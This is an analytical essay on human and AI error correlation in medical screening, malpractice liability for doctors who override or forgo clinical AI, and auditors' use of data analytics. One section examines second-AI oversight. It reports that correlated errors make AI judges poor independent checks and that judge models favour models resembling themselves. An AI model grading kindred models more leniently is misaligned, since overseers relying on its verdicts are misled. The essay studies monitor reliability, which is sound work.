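If either reader can raise an alarm, the pair will miss fewer problems than either alone but raise more false alarms. Suppose the AI wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients and the radiologist wrongly flags 7%. If those errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags 1 − 0.95 × 0.93, or about 11.7%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, more of them fall on the same patients, and the pair wrongly flags about 8.9%.

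Correlation therefore reduces both the extra cancers a second reader finds and the false alarms that reader adds, but not in equal proportion. Imagine 100,000 women of whom 600 have cancer, with the AI missing 60 of the cancers. An independent radiologist with the miss rate in the example would find 48 of those 60 and add about 6,600 false alarms, or roughly 140 for each extra cancer found. If the radiologist's misses and false alarms each have a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's, the radiologist finds only 12 more cancers and adds about 3,800 false alarms, or roughly 320 for each extra cancer found.

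Hospitals can limit the damage by sending disagreements to another reader before recalling anyone, as in the tie-breaks that Berger and colleagues simulated. However, the extra reader may reject a correct alarm.

Letting a reviewer overrule the AI is riskier than letting her only raise an alarm. Suppose an AI is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, and a reviewer corrects half of its 100 mistakes. That fixes 50 cases, but if she also reverses 6% of its correct answers, she spoils 54. If the AI is right in 990 cases, correcting half of its mistakes fixes only 5, and 6 bad reversals make the results worse. So the reviewer has to be more selective about overruling the AI as it improves, unless the mistakes she fixes are much more serious than the ones she introduces. If she can request another look but cannot clear a case that the AI has flagged, she may still add false alarms, but she cannot cause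 the more serious error of a missed cancer.

People with access to a better AI sometimes lose much of its advantage. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Putting a person in charge of that model therefore produced worse results than using its answers directly. It is unclear from these scores whether the physicians rejected good answers or failed to ask for them.

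### When a weak check is not worth having

The clearest reason to drop a human check is that it catches nothing the AI misses. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two groups of physicians on 40 cases. The model was right on 36. On 23 cases, most of the senior physicians were right before they had the model's help, and the model was also right on all of those. On the four cases the model missed, most physicians in both groups were wrong too.

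With only four such cases, this could partly be bad luck, but it also shows why a correlation can mislead on its own. The correlation between the model's misses and the senior group's is about 0.39, lower than the 0.5 in the earlier example. Yet 0.39 is the highest value those two miss rates allow, because the physicians missed so many cases that the model got right. The share of the AI's misses that the person catches is a better, more direct measure.

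A human check that catches some of the AI's misses is worth keeping only if the harm it prevents outweighs the extra false alarms, the mistaken reversals and the reviewer's time. An independent reader who catches 80% of the AI's misses may be worth keeping when those misses are cancers, but not when they are typing errors in an invoice. The check also becomes harder to justify as the AI improves, because the reviewer still has to read every case but there are fewer misses to find.

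Even then, it may make sense to have people judge a random sample of cases without AI. If an AI makes one mistake in a thousand cases, someone who reviews every case does a lot of work for each mistake found. But if a software update raises the rate to one in fifty, independent readings of a few hundred cases would probably reveal the increase, provided the readers can recognise the new mistakes. This kind of check is useful for detecting changes in the software, so a hospital cannot measure its value by counting the diagnoses that reviewers corrected.

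### Could a second AI do the checking?

A second AI would be cheaper than a radiologist and would not get tired. The same formula applies to it, so its value as a check depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the first. Researchers have found a lot of overlap between the errors of different language models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend across 130 models. Even after adjusting for accuracy, they also found that a model acting as a judge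 gave higher marks to models that resembled it.

Many of the models in those two papers are now obsolete, but a 2026 paper had similar findings. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Under a standard formula, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of models and *r* is the correlation, nine such models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models could never raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

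Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on tasks like this, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favors people, though, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake shared by most people would count as correct. Forecasting is a firmer test because predictions can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

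Adding more models does not remove the problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were near the frontier in mid-2026. Every model got the same 17 of 330 problems wrong on a mathematics benchmark (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The exact figure is uncertain because an error in the answer key would look just like a mistake that every model shared. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

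Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that choosing the second model from a different developer did little to stop both from accepting the same false claims. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share did not fall. In the formula, part of the overlap comes from the term *ah*, which depends only on how often each model is wrong, so making the errors less correlated does not reduce it. On average, disagreement with a second model exposed only about 40% of the better model's errors.

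An inexpensive check that exposes 40% of errors may be worth buying. Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 48 programs written by AI. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Having three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that voting achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that independence would have given, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all the programs.

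A second AI is therefore worth adding where it costs little, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as an independent check. A person may be more independent. Zöller and colleagues found that when two language models both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they were more likely to have chosen the same one than a physician and a model who were both wrong. But a human reviewer isn't necessarily independent either.

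Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that independence is a property of a pair and must be measured for each pair. A reviewer may be independent of one AI but make the same mistakes as another. Two companies with separate staff, budgets and management can share blind spots if they license the same model. The paper, which is about software security, also recommends conventional tools such as program analysers and proof checkers. These do not learn from the same data as the AI, but they can check only the properties that someone has specified.

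Ghanem suggests measuring independence by planting flaws that did not come from the AI and counting how many the reviewer misses. The reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own flaws, divided by the miss rate on the planted ones, is 1 if the reviewer and the AI err independently. The reviewer in the earlier example misses 20% of problems overall. If she is independent, she also misses 20% of the problems the AI missed, but at a correlation of 0.5 she misses 80% of them, so the ratio is 4. An institution would have to repeat this measurement after every change of model, and separately for each kind of flaw, because a reviewer can be independent on one kind and not on another.

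Ghanem also argues that a person's independence from a machine "erodes with exposure". One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The paper reports no experiment of its own, but proposes comparing the ratio when reviewers see the machine's verdict before recording their own judgment with the ratio when they see it afterwards. If our reviewer saw the verdict first and stopped looking wherever the AI had found nothing, she would miss every flaw the AI missed, and the ratio would reach 5, the highest possible for someone who misses 20% of planted flaws.

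## Can a clinician be found negligent for working without AI or overruling it?

A court in the United States or England could find a doctor negligent for overruling an AI or for never consulting one, but not for that alone. Judges have decided almost no such cases, so lawyers have to reason from older technologies and from experiments with mock jurors. A radiologist who reads scans independently will sometimes disagree with the software, and sometimes the patient will be worse off as a result. How freely she can disagree depends partly on how a court would judge her decision.

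A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this injured her. The formal burden of proof stays with the patient even if the hospital presumes that unaided work is deficient. But the standard of care can change. Once competent doctors in a field routinely use AI, proof that her doctor did not use it is strong evidence of substandard care.

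### Radios, X-rays and eye tests

In 1928 the tugboat *T.J. Hooper* was towing coal along the Atlantic coast without a working radio. Its crew missed the storm warnings, and barges under tow sank. Some tug owners had radios and some didn't, so the *Hooper*'s owners could say they had broken no general custom. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, ruled against them in 1932. He wrote that a whole trade may "have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts ultimately decide which precautions it must take. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, trace the modernising tendency of American negligence law to this case.

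Fifteen years later, Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose an AI reading costs a hospital $10 per scan and prevents one missed brain bleed in every 20,000 scans, each of which would do $1 million of harm. Then *PL* is $50 per scan, and a hospital that goes without the software looks negligent. But if the software's false alarms also cost patients $45 per scan in needless tests, the net benefit is $5 per scan, less than the $10 the software costs, and going without it is reasonable.

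American courts were slower to second-guess doctors, and for a long time a doctor who did what other doctors did had a strong defence. The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which ophthalmologists had not given a patient under 40 a timely test for glaucoma. The profession did not routinely test people that young, but Washington State's Supreme Court held that reasonable prudence required the test because it was cheap and the disease does serious damage. The decision drew a lot of criticism, and no other court followed it directly.

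By 2009, however, almost half the states had moved from asking what most doctors do to asking what a reasonable doctor would do. Even under the older approach, a useful technology could quickly become compulsory. In 1910 a Washington court would not treat the failure to take an X-ray as conclusive proof of negligence, after hearing that doctors used X-rays only out of extreme care. By 1928 an Oregon court had accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to make a case of negligence.

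Courts can also treat a technology as the standard of care too early. Initial studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heart during labour would halve deaths and cerebral palsy. Froomkin and colleagues recount that later studies undermined those predictions, but juries kept finding against doctors who had not used the monitoring properly or at all. Courts could make a similar mistake with colonoscopy software if they take a higher adenoma count as proof of better care.

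English law gives doctors more discretion. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without muscle relaxants or restraints. The court found no negligence, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the practice. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, made clear that such an opinion must have a logical basis. A doctor who works without AI therefore needs to show only that a responsible group of colleagues would do the same and can defend it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that courts have used *Bolitho* to question doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology when the possible harm was serious, even if unlikely. Courts also expect a doctor who departs from official clinical guidelines to explain why, but this mild duty to justify does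 not extend to departures from a machine's advice.

### When would working without AI become negligent?

Froomkin and colleagues argue that if a machine becomes demonstrably better than human doctors at diagnosis in some specialty, going without it would be unreasonable unless it cost a great deal. This would apply first in states that ask what a reasonable doctor would do. Cost is a weaker excuse than it was for earlier medical equipment, because a hospital can send its scans to software running elsewhere. The change would take longer in states that still defer to custom, but custom would also require AI once most specialists used it. They predict that hospitals and insurers would adopt AI before a court ruled against them, because "reliance on human diagnosticians will become the risky legal strategy."

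A doctor accused of falling behind can sometimes show that a respected minority of the profession practises the same way. Froomkin and colleagues do not think this defence would protect doctors who refused to adopt a demonstrably better technology. They are probably right when everyone agrees the technology is better, but the evidence is seldom that clear. An endoscopist who leaves the detection software off can already cite a guideline panel that recommends against using it routinely.

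They are more pessimistic about overrides, writing that a doctor who overrides the machine takes "a terrible malpractice risk" as long as the machine alone is significantly more likely to be right than the doctor. They regard this as a danger and propose changing the standard of care to require doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis.

An override should be judged by how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the clinician, not by its overall accuracy. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the AI was right in 77% of all cases but in only about 62% of its disagreements with people. A patient's lawyer would cite the overall accuracy, and the doctor's lawyer could respond with the lower figure only if someone had recorded enough unaided judgments to calculate it.

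Berz rejects the idea that an AI's better average performance creates a duty by itself. One reason is that doctors usually cannot tell how likely an AI is to be wrong about the patient in front of them. They can prescribe a drug without knowing the details of its trials because they know it met clear standards of safety and effectiveness, and Berz argues that the approval process for AI offers no such assurance. This is a good objection to many products, but it is weaker for the one that the MASAI trial tested in breast screening.

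Berz also objects that software may outperform the average doctor but not a particular one, so a patient would have to show that the AI's superiority was decisive in her case, with her doctor. This is hard to reconcile with the objective standard of care, which Berz also describes. Courts ask what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and they don't normally excuse individuals for being different. The argument is stronger on causation. If a radiologist is unusually good at spotting small bleeds, the software might have added nothing, and its absence might not have caused the injury. But the radiologist would need a record of her unaided performance to prove it.

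Berz also worries that an AI can improve results overall while doing worse for an ethnic minority or for people with rare conditions. If doctors had to follow the AI because its average results were better, those patients would get worse care so that others could benefit.

Berz sets three conditions for a duty to use an AI tool: regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its data, purpose and limits to judge when it applies. A duty to follow a particular recommendation also requires that doctors can understand in clinical terms why the AI made it. This additional requirement may be too strict. A heat map showing which part of a scan influenced the software can look convincing when the software is wrong, and a good trial is often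 a better reason to trust a recommendation than an explanation of it.

Once those conditions hold, Berz's position is closer to that of Froomkin and colleagues than it first appears. The "default expectation" would be that the doctor uses the tool, and a doctor who did not would have to explain why. It would be a sufficient reason that the tool was unavailable, that the patient fell outside the group it was designed for, or that the patient had refused it, but general unease would not be. Work done without the tool would therefore be presumed deficient, but only if a public body had examined the tool first. The doctor would have to use the tool but not necessarily agree with it, which would leave room for an independent reading.

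Berz also asks doctors to document whether they accepted, modified or set aside the AI's output. English courts can hold missing evidence against whoever should have kept it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, the court looked more favourably on the claimant's evidence because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments. On the same reasoning, a court could also look more favourably on a patient's evidence if the doctor had followed a wrong recommendation and written nothing down. Blind acceptance can be negligent too, for instance when the recommendation contradicts the patient's other test results. Froomkin and colleagues agree that a doctor who relied on a ludicrous machine diagnosis would be negligent even after machine diagnosis had become the standard of care.

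Real cases offer little guidance so far. Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The case concerned the developer's responsibility, so it doesn't establish whether a doctor would have been negligent for ignoring the tool or not using it.

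### What mock jurors do with an override

With so few cases to study, researchers have asked people to judge doctors in short written stories, called vignettes. In March 2020, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had about 2,000 US adults each read one of four versions of a story for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In the story, a hospital's AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The researchers excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but including them did not change the pattern of results.

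Physicians who accepted advice to give the standard dose scored 5.77, and those who rejected it scored 3.87. The gap reflects both overruling the AI and giving an unusual dose, because the physicians who rejected that advice did both. Arranging the four scores by the dose the physician gave separates the two effects. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, later ran the same experiment on three more groups, whose scores are in the other columns.

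| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

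In 2020, agreeing with the AI improved the physician's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the physician gave. Giving the standard dose improved it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had advised it. Agreement with the AI therefore mattered more to participants than standard practice did, which counts against the assumption that standard treatment will protect a doctor. Hindsight may explain part of this result. The patient always came to harm, so participants could infer that the AI had been wrong when the physician followed it and right when the physician did not.

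The effect was much smaller in the American replication. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71 (5.45 against 4.74), and agreeing with the AI added only 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly emphasise that the pattern was the same, but the size of the effect matters to a doctor deciding whether to disagree. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The two surveys used different samples, so the decline may not reflect a real change in attitudes, but it does not support that prediction.

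German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 248 German physicians from four academic hospitals to imagine themselves in that role. They were more lenient than laypeople overall, but they too thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. They rated giving the standard dose against the AI's advice only 0.24 points lower than giving it with the AI's support, a difference that could easily be chance. A physician who overrides the AI to give standard care may therefore be fairly safe before such experts, though a sample this small could have missed a moderate penalty.

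Even the American physicians who gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice received ratings close to the middle of the scale, and we cannot infer from these ratings alone how many of them would have lost in court.

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked participants for something closer to a verdict. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, they gave more than 1,300 people two cases in which a patient or family sues a radiologist. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. In the other, the radiologist missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. Each case came in five versions, one of which didn't involve AI. The other four varied whether the AI found the abnormality and whether participants learned how often it makes errors.

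In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had no AI. Half did when the AI also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI found it. The radiologist missed the bleed each time, so contradicting a correct AI raised the share siding with the patient by close to 20 percentage points compared with having no AI. In the chest case, participants also judged radiologists more harshly if they had disagreed with an AI that found the abnormality.

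The effect was weaker when participants were told about the AI's errors. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein reports that participants who knew about the AI's errors were also more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it. A defence lawyer would therefore want to show the jury the AI's error rates, preferably from the radiologist's own hospital.

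The same team then tested whether the order of the work matters, in a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a patient with suspected bleeding in the brain. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of the 142 people who read the first version thought she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 who read the second. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* gives these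 shares as nearly 75% and 53%. With groups of that size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points.

The result after two readings is close to the 56% found for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, which used the same brain case. Recording a judgment before seeing the software's result may therefore remove most of the legal penalty for disagreeing with it, and it preserves an independent check. But the radiologist who read first without AI also looked at the scan twice, and participants may have given her credit for the extra effort. The experiment can't show whether the independent first reading or the second look helped. Even so, hospitals that want independent readings also have a legal argument for them.

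### The doctor who never consulted the AI

Nearly all of these experiments concern doctors who received AI advice and rejected it, so they provide little evidence that doctors must use AI. Tobia and colleagues warn that their results do not apply to physicians who never received AI advice, and so cannot support a conclusion that hospitals should avoid introducing AI. Tacconelli and colleagues likewise limit their findings to tools that a hospital has already adopted.

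Only the study by Bernstein and colleagues has a version without AI, and it gives no sign that jurors think worse of unaided work. Participants judged the radiologist who missed the bleed on her own less harshly than the one who contradicted the software. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved. But participants in the version without AI had no reason to think any was available, so the study doesn't show how they would judge a radiologist who had the software and left it off.

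None of these experiments includes a doctor who has the software but doesn't use it, which is the case that matters for a duty to adopt. Jurors might treat that choice like working without AI, or they might judge it more harshly than an override, because a doctor who overrules the software has at least looked at its answer. Researchers could easily test this by adding a version of the brain case in which the hospital owns the software and the radiologist chooses not to open it.

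It would also be a mistake for a hospital manager to conclude from the 56% and the three-quarters that it is safer not to buy the software. A doctor's legal risk is the probability that a patient comes to harm multiplied by the probability that a court would then blame the doctor. The vignette experiments can estimate only the second probability, because they begin after the patient has come to harm. Software that finds more bleeds should reduce the first.

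The same arithmetic applies to a single override. If courts would blame doctors for 75% of harmful overrides and 50% of harmful acceptances, overruling the AI is legally safer only when it makes harm less than two-thirds as likely as accepting its advice would. A doctor who is very sure the AI is wrong therefore protects both herself and the patient by overruling it, but one who thinks she is only slightly more likely to be right has a legal reason to accept its advice.

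### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

Online survey participants do not hear the evidence a jury would. In an American trial, each side calls its own medical expert, and the defence's expert would probably explain why a careful radiologist might dismiss the software's mark. The defence could also present the AI's error rates, which made participants in Bernstein's experiment more lenient. The simplest vignettes may therefore exaggerate the penalty for overriding the AI. They also leave patients very little to prove, because the researchers fix the facts. In the chemotherapy case, for instance, Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that nobody disputed what had caused the harm.

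Juries also deliberate, which could enlarge a difference between individuals. Among twelve people drawn at random from those who read about a single reading, at least seven would start out against the radiologist about 94% of the time, compared with about 47% for those who read about two readings. These figures describe only where a jury might begin, because discussion and expert evidence could then change many minds.

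Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. The experiments still matter because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, each side considers what a jury would probably do when it bargains. Evidence that jurors dislike overrides could therefore raise the price of settling a case that involves one. But settlements are mostly private and set no precedent, so insurers and hospital lawyers could come to treat disagreement with AI as expensive for years before any court ruled that it was negligent.

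The vignettes are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. In several samples and two kinds of medical case, people judged a doctor more harshly for contradicting an AI in at least some circumstances. How much more harshly varied greatly with details such as whether the doctor had looked at the case before seeing the AI's output and what the jurors knew about the AI.

### Defensive medicine

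Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from being sued. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists feel pressure to agree with the software because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high." Patients then go through the worry and discomfort of follow-up tests, which everyone helps pay for.

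Suppose that software flags 100 scans for possible bleeds, and a radiologist thinks each flag has a 2% chance of being right. If she dismisses them all, she will probably be right on 98 and miss two bleeds, and both patients' lawyers will find the AI's warning in the file. Courts would see only those two mistakes, because nobody sues over a correct override. If she instead orders another test for everyone, 98 patients will probably have a test they did not need, but few are likely to sue over it.

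The threat of a lawsuit mainly discourages a radiologist from dismissing the software's alarms. She runs little legal risk in reporting a tumour that the software missed, since the worst likely result is an unnecessary test. In the MASAI trial, radiologists seem to have kept false alarms low partly by dismissing doubtful findings. If they became too worried about liability to do so, screening could lose part of that benefit even though the software had not changed.

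The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, wants to move some of the legal risk away from doctors. On 29 October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also objects to the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can leave customers to pay for harm the product causes. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that nobody should expect physicians to prevent AI from harming patients when they control little of how it is built and deployed.

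In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Where a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation held responsible for any harmful errors. There is a good case for this, because a doctor may have no way to check what information an AI used. It might, for example, make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results.

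But the proposed protection is for doctors whose AI failed, and it is unclear whether a doctor who overruled the AI would count as having used it as intended. If legislators protected doctors who followed a tool but left those who disagreed with it to ordinary malpractice law, doctors would have more incentive to agree. Legislators could avoid this by extending the same protection to doctors who recorded their own careful judgment before looking at the AI's answer.

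## Must auditors now defend sampling and personal judgment?

Neither the American nor the British audit regulator requires auditors to use AI or to explain why they worked without it. Most of the extra paperwork falls on auditors who do use it. But audit firms can set stricter rules for their staff, clients can object to paying for hours that software might save, and an auditor who misses a fraud may have to defend her methods to a jury.

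An audit opinion gives investors *reasonable assurance*, a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement (an error or fraud large enough to affect their decisions). Auditors cannot check every transaction of a large company by hand, so they usually test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose they pick 60 invoices at random from 10,000. If 5% are wrong, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. The chance falls to about 45% if 1% are wrong, and to 0.6% if there is a single fraudulent invoice. Random samples usually reveal common errors but often miss rare ones, so auditors also deliberately select large or odd-looking items.

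### What testing everything adds

*Audit data analytics* is software that examines all of a client's transactions instead of a sample. It can list every sale whose shipping date does not match its invoice, or every entry that a particular employee made. If a single fraudulent invoice breaks a rule the software checks, the software will find it. However, it can test only what the company has recorded.

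A hypothetical company reports a profit of £500,000. Its software matches every recorded sale and bill to the right paperwork, and all of these records are correct. But a manager has left a £200,000 bill from a supplier unrecorded in a drawer. Customers also owe the company £2 million, and the managers assume that customers will never pay 2% of this, although past experience suggests 8%.

| | In the accounts | What they should show |
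|---|---|---|
| Sales | £5,000,000 | £5,000,000 |
| Recorded bills | £4,460,000 | £4,460,000 |
| Bill in the drawer | £0 | £200,000 |
| Allowance for unpaid debts | £40,000 | £160,000 |
| Profit | £500,000 | £180,000 |

The software has tested 100% of the entries, but the profit is still nearly three times what it should be because one bill was never entered and the allowance for unpaid customer debts, though calculated correctly, rests on an assumption that is too optimistic. To find the bill, an auditor has to start outside the company's ledger, for example with payments made after the end of the year, and work back. Software can help with that search and with comparing past allowances to what customers eventually paid, but someone has to think of making these checks.

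AI tools that look for entries unlike the rest can also miss unusual entries that a company makes consistently. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, gives a hypothetical example in *AI in audit* (2025). If a company always posts certain transactions to a strange account, they look normal to the software, so the audit firm in the example also runs a set of fixed rules. When its auditors ask why the software flagged the entries it did, they find that some were correct and looked odd only because other entries, which the software had not flagged, had the wrong descriptions.

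Full coverage can also mean a shallower look at each item. The FRC acknowledges in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that AI results for a whole population may be less conclusive about any one item than traditional testing. An auditor with a sample of 60 can read the contract behind each invoice and trace the money into the bank, while software that compares dates and amounts on 10,000 invoices may do neither. A sensible audit would probably use both, with the software choosing some of the invoices that a person examines closely.

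### How jurors judge the method

The experiments on doctors' liability didn't test the case of a doctor who has software and doesn't use it, but an older experiment on auditors comes closer. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) gave real jurors a hypothetical lawsuit over a failed audit, in which the auditor had followed a decision aid's recommendation, overridden it or not used the aid at all. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held the auditor more responsible for overriding it than for not using it, and less responsible for following it, even though its recommendation turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference.

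This gives an auditor who distrusts a reliable tool a reason not to use it. Jurors may blame her less for never consulting it than for consulting it and disagreeing. The audit then misses whatever the tool would have found, and nobody learns how often her judgment differs from the tool's. But the study is more than twenty years old, and jurors who use AI themselves may now be less forgiving of an auditor who ignores it.

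A more recent experiment, *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion and Use of Audit Data Analytics* (Barr-Pulliam, Brown and Sanderson, 2022), found that jurors sometimes judged auditors more harshly for sampling than for full testing. In the working paper, 800 American adults eligible for jury service read about a pension fund suing a shipping company's auditors, who had missed a material misstatement of revenue. In half of the versions of the case, the auditors had tested a sample of shipments, and in the other half they had used software to test them all.

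The experiment also varied whether the auditors had given a clean opinion on the company's internal controls (the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud) or warned investors of a serious weakness in them. Overall, 35% of participants found the auditors negligent, but this rose to 42% when the auditors had used sampling and given the controls a clean opinion.

On a scale of guilt from 0 to 100, auditors who gave a clean opinion on controls scored about 6 points worse if they had sampled than if they had tested everything. When the opinion was a warning, auditors who had tested everything scored about 5 points worse than those who had sampled. Barr-Pulliam and her colleagues count the first difference as a finding and the second as no difference, although the two are similar in size. They used one-sided tests, which make it easier to confirm a prediction. Under the more common two-sided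 test, neither difference would reach the usual threshold for significance. There is somewhat better evidence that the effect of the method depends on the opinion. Averaged over both opinions, the method made no clear difference.

Foreseeability may explain the reversal. Participants thought the failure most foreseeable when the auditors had both warned of weak controls and tested every transaction. They may have reasoned that auditors who knew there was a problem and looked at everything should have found it. Testing everything can therefore raise jurors' expectations of an auditor, even though audit firms insist that it gives investors no more than reasonable assurance. Participants seem to have accepted this when asked directly, rating the assurance that the accounts were free of material misstatement at 5.8 out of 10 with either method.

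Jurors may also care more about how much the auditors checked than about whether they used advanced software. Barr-Pulliam and her colleagues cite a 2017 study by Maksymov and Nelson in which larger samples led to fewer findings of negligence. In another study, by Ballou, Grenier and Reffett, jurors viewed full testing no more favourably than sampling, but preferred full testing to predictive software.

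An experiment in *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence* (Olvera, Kipp and colleagues, 2020) seems to point the other way. Jurors judged auditors more negligent when AI chose which exceptions to follow up than when members of the audit team did. Someone has to make that choice because software that tests everything often produces more exceptions than a team can pursue. Negligence ratings were highest when AI chose and the profession had no standard on using analytics.

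In the experiment by Olvera and colleagues, the auditors used analytics whether AI or people chose the exceptions, so these results conflict less than they appear to. Jurors may want software to check everything and a person to decide what deserves attention. Jurors in the 2002 study blamed auditors less for following a decision aid, perhaps because of what the jurors knew about its reliability. Researchers could test both explanations by giving jurors the same lawsuit with sampling, full testing with human follow-up, or full testing with AI follow-up, and telling half of the jurors how often the AI is wrong.

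Lawyers now seem more concerned about careless use of AI than about failure to use it. The law firm DAC Beachcroft names six obvious liability risks for audit firms, all of which concern firms that use AI. They include relying on unreviewed output and failing to investigate anomalies.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of public companies. It changed its standards on audit evidence in *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), which apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For most companies, auditors will first apply the new rules to the 2026 accounts.

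An investor group asked the PCAOB to consider requiring certain analytical tools, partly to help detect fraud. The PCAOB declined because a requirement was outside the scope of the project and a rule based on today's technology could quickly become outdated. Auditors may still test everything, select particular items or draw a sample, and they do not have to explain why they chose a method without software. The amendments cover data analysis in general and leave AI for later.

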